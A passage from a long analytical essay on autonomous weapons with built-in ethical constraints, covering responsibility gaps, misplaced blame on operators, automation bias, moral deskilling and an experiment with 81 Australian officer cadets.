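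Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the argument that machines should be moral because they operate in dangerous settings. A machine can operate where lives are at stake without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator decides what to do and is responsible for the decision. Athena AI, which warns soldiers about protected people, is a fairly close military counterpart.

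Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim that moral machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals and wars. They argue that a robot without a moral role needs no more moral reasoning than a hospital coffee machine does, and that people choose whether to give it one. The inevitability argument therefore assumes the delegation it ought to justify. They would call most of these machines "safe robots" and place a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

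Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, reply that machine ethics is compatible with people still making the decision. They recommend keeping humans in the loop where, for example, people disagree about the ethics. They think engineers will inevitably build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they want those machines to have ethical constraints. They do not regard such machines as morally responsible, and they want designers and builders to take the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour.

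The Andersons would not let a machine act autonomously where it might face a choice on which there was no ethical consensus. Their own work concerns robots that care for the elderly, but the same condition can be applied to weapons. Nearly everyone agrees that a missile should not hit an ambulance, so a veto on striking ambulances would meet the condition. A robot that applied the ethical governor's harm limits by itself would not meet it, because there is no agreement about how many civilian deaths a given target justifies. The Andersons' reply therefore defends the veto-only weapon much better than it defends Arkin's robot. Their condition is also only a recommendation, and the governor's software would run just as well if its owner ignored it.

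Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who also contributed to the replies, argues that if a task requires moral agency when people do it, giving it to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role, whether or not the machine contains ethical software. He adds that Corti is not a counterexample, because it only advises.

Fossa's account seems right for weapons. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving already determines who gets shot, and adding rules to it would delegate nothing further. Ethical software does not presuppose that a machine chooses targets, because software that can only veto an attack chooses no targets. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection is then left with a causal worry, that a minister who would never approve the sentry gun without ethical software might approve the same gun with it.

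An article on OxPol, the University of Oxford's politics blog, argues that an action isn't necessarily legal just because the governor permits it, since ethics and law depend on judgment. A stone never breaks the law against killing, for example, but nobody would credit it with obeying that law. The minister might be persuaded otherwise because the governor's rules come from the law of war.

A simpler reply to the minister is that the commander still has the legal duty to check the attacks before launch, and the governor's approval cannot fulfil it for her. Officials who treated that approval as proof of legality would be making an ordinary legal mistake, which a competent military lawyer should catch. The critics' argument holds only if lawyers miss such mistakes, and whether they do would be worth investigating.

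### From acceptance to use

Public opinion has some legal importance. The Martens Clause in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions invokes the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls showing opposition to autonomous weapons as evidence that the weapons would offend public conscience, although lawyers disagree about how to interpret the clause. If the public came to accept the weapons, campaigners would lose one of their arguments for a ban. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that support for restrictions may not last if autonomous weapons prove better than human-operated ones at telling targets apart.

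Public opinion may also affect what armed forces do. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. That finding is about force in general, and Jungherr and colleagues still consider it an open question whether policymakers treat public opinion as a constraint on military AI.

Armed forces have other reasons to delegate. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, need fewer staff and keep working when communications fail. A force that values these advantages may buy the weapons whatever the public thinks, and a flattering name gives other forces little reason to buy them. The label is likely to matter most between these extremes, such as when a legislature is divided over funding a programme. Even then, the extra delegation would increase deaths overall only if it caused more deaths than the restraints prevented, as in the earlier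 break-even example.

### The humane-war parallel

In *Humane* (2021), Samuel Moyn, a historian and legal scholar at Yale, argues that efforts to make war more humane helped make it more acceptable, a historical parallel that critics can use. His main example is the United States after 2001. Lawyers and activists fought hard over torture, detention and the civilians killed by drones, while whether the country should still be at war received less attention. Moyn draws on Tolstoy, whose Prince Andrei says in *War and Peace* that armies should take no prisoners, because nations would then go to war only for causes worth dying for.

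Renic and Schwarz (2023) write in *Crimes of Dispassion* that systematic killing has long been associated with some of the darkest episodes in history, but that people increasingly present it as desirable in war, particularly when they discuss military AI. A machine that kills by rule, without anger or fear, can sound like an improvement on soldiers.

Moyn's argument, unlike the complaint about misleading names, does not require anyone to be deceived. Suppose the public knows exactly how well a veto works and approves more strikes because of it. The critics' second claim would then be false, since the acceptance matches the machine's abilities, but more people might still die. Better engineering would answer the complaint about names but could make Moyn's problem worse, because a more humane weapon gives people a better reason to stop objecting.

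Herzog's experiment supports this somewhat, because expected civilian casualties affected people's approval of a strike more than anything else in the study. *Algorithmic Aversion?* is less relevant because its participants chose between two drones for an operation already under way. Their choices could not show whether a more accurate drone would have made them favour more operations.

The history is harder to interpret than the experiments. Fear of terrorism, the absence of conscription, and the use of drones that put no pilots at risk also prolonged American wars after 2001. It is difficult to tell how much of the public's patience came from believing the wars were humane and how much came from few American families having suffered because of them. A war can also be popular without being humane. The Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War killed hundreds of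 thousands of civilians and had strong public support.

Using the parallel against restraints also raises a moral objection. Humanitarian rules save people now, including prisoners whom their captors would otherwise shoot. Prince Andrei's policy would kill those prisoners in the hope of preventing later wars. Leaving a working veto out of a missile to keep the public appalled by missiles would apply the same policy on a smaller scale, and ambulance crews would be killed as a result. A critic can avoid this objection by supporting the veto and opposing only the label, or only the weapons that choose their own targets.

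Humanitarian rules also give people a standard for condemning what armies do. Americans who supported the Vietnam War could still recognize the My Lai massacre as a crime, and news of it strengthened opposition to the war. In that case the rules made the war less acceptable, the opposite of what we would expect from Moyn's argument.

If the armed forces published a weapon's rules and the logs of its attacks, a journalist could ask after a strike on a hospital why the weapon had fired at something its rules protected. But if they kept the rules and logs secret, officials could answer every accusation by saying that the weapon's ethical governor had approved the strike, and nobody outside the armed forces could check.

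## Who answers for a killing when the weapon applies the rules

An official who replies that the ethical governor approved a strike has explained why the weapon fired, but has not named anyone who will answer for the dead. Critics have three separate worries about this, and discussions often mix them up:

- Nobody is responsible. The weapon has killed wrongfully, and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.
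- Somebody is responsible, but observers blame the machine.
- Somebody is responsible, but the blame falls on another person, usually a junior one who was close to the weapon.

Whether a responsibility gap exists depends on what is fair, so no survey could show it. We can study misplaced blame through experiments and case histories because it is a matter of what people actually do. The two problems also need different remedies. Better records might stop a disciplinary board from punishing the wrong lieutenant, but they would be useless if nobody could fairly be blamed.

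### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The standard argument for a gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction or misread the scene. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should charge instead. His argument runs:

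1. Armed forces may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for a choice that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either, if the weapon really chose the target itself.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left, so armed forces may not use such a weapon.

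Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds, as a practical reason, that prosecutors need someone to prosecute. He accepts the occasional accident that is nobody's fault and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

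Sparrow accepts that programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if the manufacturer has told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway becomes responsible. If the weapon learns from experience, he thinks blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow considers whether a commander could answer for an autonomous weapon's killings as an officer answers for an artillery barrage. The officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths if they do. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning applies to a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not to one that makes its own choices. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot fully understand what they do. The adult who commands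 them doesn't control them, and the children are not fit to be punished.

The machine's owners could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

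### What encoded rules change

Sparrow already assumed that people would program these weapons to follow rules. But his claims about programmers and commanders depend on the weapon forming and revising its own aims. People write the ethical governor's prohibitions, and in the version Arkin's team built, the robot could not rewrite them.

Sparrow stipulates that his aircraft recognized the surrender, so a working governor with a rule about surrender would have blocked the attack. If the attack happened anyway, investigators could ask whether somebody left the rule out, wrote it badly or switched the module off, any of which could be traced to a person. Encoded rules therefore weaken the argument for a responsibility gap, because they make the weapon's conduct easier to predict and its failures easier to explain. The software that recognizes people and objects remains less predictable, but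 a weapon that mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters is closer to a stray shell, for which Sparrow would hold the commander responsible.

The rules do not make the machine itself answerable. Sparrow mentions restraining a machine through its programming as something that might pass for punishment, and Arkin's guilt variable does roughly this when it disables a helicopter's weapons. But this does not punish the helicopter, because nobody would owe it an apology if the reported casualties had never happened.

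Defenders of ethical machinery can therefore claim, with some justification, that Sparrow's argument is weakest against the machines they want to build. It applies best to a weapon with considerable independence but no moral responsibility. A machine that was a full ethical agent might answer for itself, though Sparrow points out that its owners would then have to worry about its death as they do about a soldier's. The argument does not apply to a veto-only weapon, since people chose the target.

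### Who remains responsible

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap even when the weapon picks the target. Schieman calls the gap "alleged" and grants that people will, in an obvious sense, bear responsibility for what lethal robots do if we deploy them. The article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

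The simplest answer is that the person who launched the weapon is responsible. A commander who switches on a drone over an inhabited district is legally the attacker. Her state is also responsible, because the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where appropriate. The weapon's designers are responsible too if their work was careless.

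Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers gives this reply some support. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Few people would say that the children's own choices left nobody responsible. But the court convicted Lubanga of recruiting and using the children, not of each killing they committed. Sparrow could fairly say that this is his point, because nobody answers for the choice of victim even when somebody answers for sending the child or the robot.

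Whether that is enough depends on what the relatives are owed. The commander can tell them who sent the weapon and why the risk seemed acceptable. But if they are entitled to somebody's reasons for killing this person in particular, there may be none, because nobody considered the matter. A governor's log would show which rules the strike satisfied, not a person's reasons for it. This narrower complaint is the part of Sparrow's argument that is hardest to rebut. As he recognizes, it applies equally to landmines, which have been used for a long time.

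### Blaming the machine

Even if somebody is always responsible, calling a machine a moral agent may make that person harder to notice. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued this in *Un-Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008). They held that computer systems, however independently they run, remain tied to the people who design and use them for human purposes. No experiment will show that a computer is a moral agent, because calling it one is a choice about how to describe it. Johnson and Miller thought it dangerous to describe computers in a way that takes attention away from designers and users.

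Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes a similar case about language models. He argues that making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and hold you to your word. A language model produces sentences that people treat as commitments, but only people can be held to a commitment. He concludes that responsibility "cannot migrate" to such systems, and that a more capable model only makes the mistake more serious. He treats guardrails as constraints that people must impose, rather than as signs of a machine's morality. On this view, a weapon's governor is the same kind of constraint as a safety catch. Fenoglio's argument implies that humans are responsible, but it doesn't settle which human, and it can't be used to predict whom people will blame.

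Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether people blame a machine more when it is called an "autonomous robot". In their first study, 145 people each read eight short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impaled a factory worker's shoulder. None of the accounts assigned blame. Four mentioned an "autonomous robot" and four mentioned a "machine", but across the study the accidents were otherwise identical. On a seven-point scale, people blamed the autonomous robots 0.29 points more than the machines. A second study, with 143 people, found a difference of 0.35. The label also led people to credit the robot with more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control, but not with more feeling.

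People in the first study also blamed a manager who was directly responsible for safety almost equally under either label, with a difference of 0.03 points that could easily be chance. A third study described a military robot involved in a civilian's death. People blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a less sophisticated one, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about the same. The University of Essex said in a press release, *Advanced army robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), that it hoped the work would help influence lawmakers. The result about the humans may be more useful to lawmakers, since it suggests that people can blame a robot without blaming the humans less.

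Johnson and Miller could reply that the questionnaire prompted people to consider the manager by asking about him or her. They worry that talk of moral machines stops people from thinking of the manager at all, and someone reading a news report about a robot that killed a civilian gets no such prompt.

Other researchers did find that blame shifts between parties. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Perhaps the manager's share of the blame falls when the machine in the story makes the mistake, but not when the machine is only given a grander name. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*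 (2019) describes a study of 164 people, who usually blamed the human when the human was operating the robot, and the robot when the human was only monitoring it. That is partly reasonable, since someone who only monitors has less control.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how much people blame an employee, a company and a robot for the same act. Its 513 American participants each read one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In half the versions, the season was dry and many people fell ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill. Knowledge had the largest effect on blame, and participants blamed all three kinds of Jarvis much more when Jarvis knew. But when people fell ill, participants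 blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented it, though this difference was only just statistically significant in one pair of versions and not significant in the other.

Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, the public would be less willing to accept a robot as the culprit after a hospital was bombed, which would be good news. But they asked only about Jarvis, so their results can't show whether people blamed a human instead. None of these researchers called a weapon "ethical" or studied the officers and judges who would decide a real case.

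### The moral crumple zone

When people do look for a human to blame, they may pick the nearest one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the firm that made it.

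One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The crew made mistakes, but they had mostly been watching the automation fly, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) applies the idea to soldiers. Devitt thinks moral responsibility requires control over one's own decisions, knowledge of the situation and the ability to act. A sane soldier can lose all three as their role in a complicated system shrinks. She calls such a soldier a "cooked apple", unlike the bad apple who knowingly breaks the rules, and doesn't think cooked apples are responsible for their decisions.

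A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a hypothetical case. At 2:47 a.m., a commander receives a recommended target with a confidence of 0.94. An ally supplied the software, and the ally's analysts, whom she has never met, built the case over 16 hours. She has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. Australian commanders are responsible for such strikes, but the article reports that published doctrine does not yet specify what standard they must meet when software recommends the target. In the story the strike goes well. If it had killed a family, an inquiry would have identified the commander who gave the order, and might not have examined anyone else's role.

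This seems to conflict with the finding that people usually blame the robot when a human is only monitoring it. But members of the public reading a story have no stake in the result, while a manufacturer or a ministry does. The public might well blame the machine while the army punishes the captain, and the people who chose the machine would be neither blamed nor punished.

Logs that record only part of what happened could make it even harder to determine who is responsible for a killing. A weapon might log every button an operator pressed, to the second, but nothing about the meeting at which officials decided how often the software could fail to recognize a red cross. Investigators who relied on that log would find plenty of evidence about the operator and none about the officials' decision.

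### A veto-only missile hits a hospital

An invented case shows what a fairer inquiry would have to establish. A commander's staff select a warehouse where enemy troops stored ammunition until they left two weeks ago. An aid group has since opened a hospital in the building, painted a red cross on the roof and reported its position, but the staff are using an old copy of the no-strike list. The commander attacks at dusk with a veto-only missile. Its software detects something like a cross and scores it at 0.62, below the 0.70 needed to abort. The missile kills 14 people.

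The commander owed the people in the building every feasible check on what the building was, and the veto doesn't count as one. Nothing in this case forced her to hurry, so relying on two-week-old intelligence and an out-of-date list looks like a serious failure. If the hospital had opened an hour before the attack and nobody had reported it, her mistake might have been honest and reasonable. Devitt notes that international law judges such decisions by what a reasonable military commander would have done.

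The programmers owed competent work and an honest account of the software's limits. Software can miss some red crosses even if nobody was negligent. If the manual warned that detection was poor at dusk, whoever used the missile at dusk anyway is responsible, according to Sparrow's point about disclosed limits. If the firm knew and kept quiet, it bears much of the responsibility. Devitt similarly compares commanders with patients, whose consent means little if the doctor has misled them. But concealment would not excuse the old list, which had nothing to do with the software.

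Somebody also chose the threshold of 0.70. At 0.60, the missile would not have hit this hospital, but it would also have aborted more lawful strikes. Whoever set the threshold was deciding whose lives to risk and owes an explanation for that decision. That person may well have been an official in the defence ministry rather than a programmer.

The testers had a duty to test the missile in the conditions where commanders would use it. If they tested it only at noon but certified it for use at any hour, they share the blame.

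Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol required the state to conduct a legal review before it adopted the weapon. The state also owed its commanders training and an up-to-date no-strike list. The Cove's article notes that scholars are still debating whether software that supports targeting decisions needs a new review after each update or retraining, and recommends a rule to trigger one. The same problem could arise with a veto. If lawyers approved the missile in January and an update in March made the software perform worse at dusk, their review would not have covered the updated version.

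| What the inquiry finds | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The current list included the hospital, and nobody checked it | The commander and her staff |
| The firm knew that the software missed crosses at dusk and hid this | The firm |
| The testers ran trials only at noon but certified the missile for any hour | The testers, and any official who knew |
| Officials raised the threshold to reduce false alarms and did not tell commanders | The officials |
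| The state installed an update without testing it | The state, and whoever approved the update |
| Everyone took proper care, but dust had covered the cross | Nobody is at fault, though the state still owes the families an explanation |

Several of these could be true at once. The bigger danger with a veto may be that five people each do slightly less than they should, and each can blame the other four.

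The table depends on good records. The Cove's article suggests that units record each strike recommended by AI, including the model, its confidence and the evidence people used to verify the target. In this case, the record would also need the version of the no-strike list, the threshold and who set the threshold. With those details, a veto weapon could be much easier to investigate than an ordinary missile, which leaves little evidence besides a crater.

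If a governed drone had found the warehouse by itself, no person would have judged that particular building. The commander would answer for sending the drone to that district, and much more would depend on the people who wrote the drone's description of an ammunition store.

### Signing for the weapon in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders settle such matters before launch in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would work through many simulated missions with lawyers and engineers, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a document setting out where the weapon may operate, which missions it may carry out, what it must record and what risks the commander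 accepts. The document would also separate the functions the manufacturer answers for from the behaviour the commander has authorized.

This goes further than Arkin's responsibility advisor, in which an operator accepts a list of rules and types a name. In the hospital case, a good directive would have required someone to write down the threshold and the conditions in which the software worked badly, and the commander would have seen both before she signed. It would also have given her some protection against becoming a crumple zone, since other people's duties would have been written down with hers.

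Devitt acknowledges that studies of advance care directives often find that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely develops as patients imagined, and that war is no more predictable. She replies that people can limit a machine to a small set of actions, and that it will not reconsider the agreement. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should be backed by a directive, but she doesn't argue for using them. The two kinds of document also differ in that a patient signs away control over her own body, whereas a commander signs for what will happen to other people's.

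Devitt's reply assumes that the machine will carry out the directive as written. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes AI agents for which that assumption fails. These agents are built on language models and could combine reports from drones, satellites and intercepted messages and help manage a battle. It is unclear how far armed forces have got in developing them, but the US military's 2026 AI strategy calls for such agents. A commander might tell one to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent would break this into smaller goals, decide which sensors to use and when to consult a human, and rearrange its priorities as the situation changed.

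Davidovic argues that this moves both initiative and the interpretation of orders from people to the agent. After a commander signed a directive for such a system, the agent would work out what her words required. Davidovic doesn't think it is enough for a person to approve every strike. Her test is whether human judgment helps explain why this target was hit and not another. She compares the person who signs off to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

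The comparison is a good one, but it also shows where responsibility might lie. We blame the police officer. If an agent took the officer's place, we would have to ask who gave it the job, what they knew about its omissions and whether they had arranged for anyone to check. Tracing responsibility would take more steps, but that doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

Davidovic accepts that human control can still reduce the risks of object-recognition software on a one-way weapon, a category that would include the veto on a missile. She wants better testing of the agents and some safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. A fixed prohibition like one of the governor's would be such a safeguard.

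Her argument raises a problem for the veto-only weapon earlier, during target selection. Suppose an AI agent had assembled the file on the warehouse and left out the aid group's report because it conflicted with older military intelligence. The staff would have approved the target in good faith, and people would still formally have chosen it.

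## Whether people take less care when the machine checks for them

Good faith would be a weaker excuse if the staff had only skimmed the file because they knew the missile had a veto. If the veto stops 80% of misdirected strikes, a fivefold increase in the number ordered would cancel its benefit, and carelessness like this could cause at least part of that increase. Critics fear that automation bias will make people careless about a particular strike, and that moral deskilling will make them worse at judging any strike over a career.

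### Automation bias in a single decision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe two kinds of mistake that result. In a commission error, someone follows the machine despite conflicting evidence, including what they can see for themselves. A soldier might shoot a farmer because the screen labels his spade a rifle. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine didn't flag something.

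A veto-only missile invites an unusual form of omission error, because its software produces no output until people have chosen the target. The staff would be relying on an alarm they expect to go off later if anything is wrong. An officer who would normally call a local aid group about a warehouse might skip the call, since the missile will look for a red cross when it arrives. But the call would have revealed a hospital even if its roof had no cross.

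Psychologists attribute automation bias largely to people's tendency to solve problems with as little effort as they can. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also describe a more self-serving motive, called moral buffering. An officer who kills a family on a machine's advice can feel that the superiors who bought it share her guilt, instead of bearing it alone. Telling officers how often the software fails might correct lazy trust but would probably do less about moral buffering, because an officer can feel that her superiors share the guilt even if she knows the machine is unreliable.

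Keeping a person involved helps only if that person really checks. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example in which software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A security officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and leaves the man alone. But Wood and Rebera warn that people in the officer's position may not understand the system, may be too slow to intervene, or may trust it too much to try.

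### Moral deskilling over a career

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues such as courage and compassion by practice, at first under the guidance of someone who already has them. A person who means to be honest, for example, still has to learn whom to tell the truth to, when, and how much of it to tell.

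Vallor argues that soldiers need practice in deciding when and how to use force. If machines take over those decisions, soldiers may never acquire the skill, or may lose it, much as machinists' skills lost their value when factories adopted automated tools. She thinks the risk remains significant even if a person supervises the machine and can intervene. She believes the loss would also matter beyond the battlefield, because military virtue separates soldiers from mercenaries and helps societies make peace and welcome their troops home.

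Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that deskilling could increase automation bias. People who can no longer judge well for themselves have to rely on the machine.

Vallor's argument is about what could happen. She calls it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills its users, and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, adds that technology could also improve people's moral skills, though she did not think markets and culture were pushing it that way. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more certain of the danger, predicting that autonomous weapons will make soldiers lax and eventually erode military ethics. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* treats the issue as serious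 but raises the question of whether "deskilling" is the right concept for analysing it.

How much practice people lose depends on the design. The staff who choose a target for a MinAI missile still have to identify it and weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military advantage. Someone who sends out a governed drone practises setting limits for a whole district but does not judge individual buildings. MaxAI, a more ambitious design, would take over even more, including the proportionality judgments that officers most need to practise. But Galliott and Scholz concede that even MinAI may make people complacent.

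### An experiment with 81 cadets

In 2024 Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels like those Athena AI displays change decisions to shoot. The Australian Army funded the work and published it as Occasional Paper 42. One of the researchers, Deane-Peter Baker, also leads the New South Wales team in DARPA's ASIMOV programme. The 81 participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and only four said they had combat experience.

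Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The gunner operated a weapon by remote control from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

In half the clips, somebody in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and took out a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past a colleague and took out a gun or a phone. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot someone holding a weapon or spared someone holding a camera or phone. Some clips had an accurate text label imitating the software's output, some had a wrong one and some had none.

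The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and showed them to 27 other cadets.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Accurate label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
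| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, and in the blurred footage the cadets did best with wrong labels. According to the paper, the three lower rows cover only the cabin clips, but they average out to the figures for all clips, so they probably cover both sets.

The object the person held mattered far more. The researchers' statistical model estimates how often cadets would decide correctly about a mislabeled person in military clothes. In clear footage, they would be right 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% if the person held a camera. In blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. By these estimates, most cadets shot the person with the camera. The researchers chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war.

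The paper nevertheless describes the cadets as hesitant to fire. It states that in clear footage they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% when they should have shot. Those percentages contradict the model. They would fit it if they instead meant that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire, and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot, were right. This seems the likelier reading, and it would mean that nearly a third of the shots in clear footage hit somebody holding a camera or a phone.

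After each clip, the cadets said how the label had affected them. In clear footage, they said that accurate labels had helped in 29.1% of cases and that wrong ones had hindered them in 34.2%. In blurred footage, these figures rose to 37.7% and 45.2%. The cadets were very confident in their decisions, even wrong ones, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear.

### What the experiment can and cannot settle

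The results favour the defenders in one respect, because wrong labels did not noticeably increase the cadets' errors. In clear footage, the error rate was 24.1% with a wrong label and 21.8% with no label, far from a fivefold increase. Cadets also said that knowing the software's limitations made them concentrate on things it would interpret poorly, such as body language, so a fallible tool may make some people look more carefully.

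Critics can point out that accurate labels did not noticeably help either. Athena AI's developers hoped labels would lead to better ethical decisions, but this experiment gives no sign that they do. It gives some support for vetoing strikes rather than only warning soldiers, since a soldier can ignore a label but not an aborted strike. A MinAI missile would not have aborted its strike on the person with the camera, though, because cameras are not on its list.

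However, the experiment was a weak test of automation bias. About half the labels the cadets saw were wrong, and the briefing had warned them that labels might be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. People are more likely to become complacent about a machine that has been right 200 times in a row. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80% reliable in future experiments, which would be a fairer test, though the labels would still be much less reliable than software that hardly ever fails.

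The researchers acknowledge other limits. The same actors reappeared, enemies acted in obviously hostile ways, some cadets felt no urgency, and none had been awake all night. The researchers also want to tell future participants more about the stakes, to see whether people use the software to spread moral responsibility when a mistake could be fatal.

The blurred round also produced only 324 decisions, so chance could easily have hidden a difference of ten percentage points between labels. The published models estimate one average effect of the labels for each set of clips, so they could have missed an effect that appeared only when cadets saw the confusing camera, when an accurate label would have been most useful.

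An earlier pilot study by the team suggested that labels have some influence on moral decisions, but the more controlled experiment did not confirm this. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the alarm about such tools is at least premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. This is reasonable for simple scenes that people can judge for themselves. But a session of about 20 minutes is too short to show whether deskilling occurs, and no participant was choosing targets for a missile that would later check them.

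### Systematic killing and the people who carry it out

Renic and Schwarz argue from history that systematic killing damages the moral agency of those who take part. By moral agency they mean, among other things, a person's ability to understand what they are doing and to recognise when they should relent. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to commit mass violence. He identified three processes:

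- authorization, in which people surrender their judgment to an authority that orders or tacitly approves the violence;
- routinization, in which killing becomes a series of procedures that leave few occasions for moral questions;
- dehumanization, in which people stop seeing their victims as human and lose some of their own humanity as moral agents.

In Vietnam, the US military measured success by the number of enemy dead. This encouraged troops to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and a conical hat was sometimes enough to make someone a suspect. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the American drone programme, in which targeting standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons make all three of Kelman's processes worse, though they do not equate such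 weapons with genocide.

Their argument concerns autonomous weapons, so it does not directly cover a weapon that can only refuse. But people chose the targets in Vietnam and in the drone programme, and if killing became routine there, it could become routine for the staff who pick targets for MinAI missiles. The veto might make this more likely, and that is worth checking.

Carelessness in authorizing strikes seems the most serious worry. Renic and Schwarz describe commanders deferring to a machine because it appears neutral and cleverer than they are. A system that can only abort strikes gives a commander no recommendation to defer to before launch. But if the missile doesn't abort, she might afterwards take that as approval, reasoning that it would have aborted if the target had been wrong. After a hundred strikes without an abort, she might start to assume before launch that the missile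 will abort if the next target is wrong.

The veto leaves in place every point where a person could object to a strike, and an abort adds another, because somebody has to ask what went wrong. The veto would contribute to routinization only if the force used it as a reason to hurry. Staff who get 30 seconds per target instead of ten minutes have less chance to object, even if the procedure has the same number of steps.

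As for dehumanization, the veto does treat people as patterns in data. A man with raised hands is spared only if the software classifies his gesture as surrender, but an ordinary missile would not check for surrender at all. Renic and Schwarz object to machines that cannot weigh a person's moral worth before attacking, and it is hard to see how this applies to a device that can only spare him. Their argument is much stronger against a governed drone, which matches people and buildings to a target profile.

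### Fear, anger and fatigue

Defenders reply that critics compare machines with ideal soldiers, when real soldiers are often frightened, angry or exhausted. Arkin makes this point in favour of robots without emotions. Renic and Schwarz accept much of this description of soldiers, and note that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan. But they answer that some of the worst killing in history was cold and calculated, so removing emotion does not guarantee restraint.

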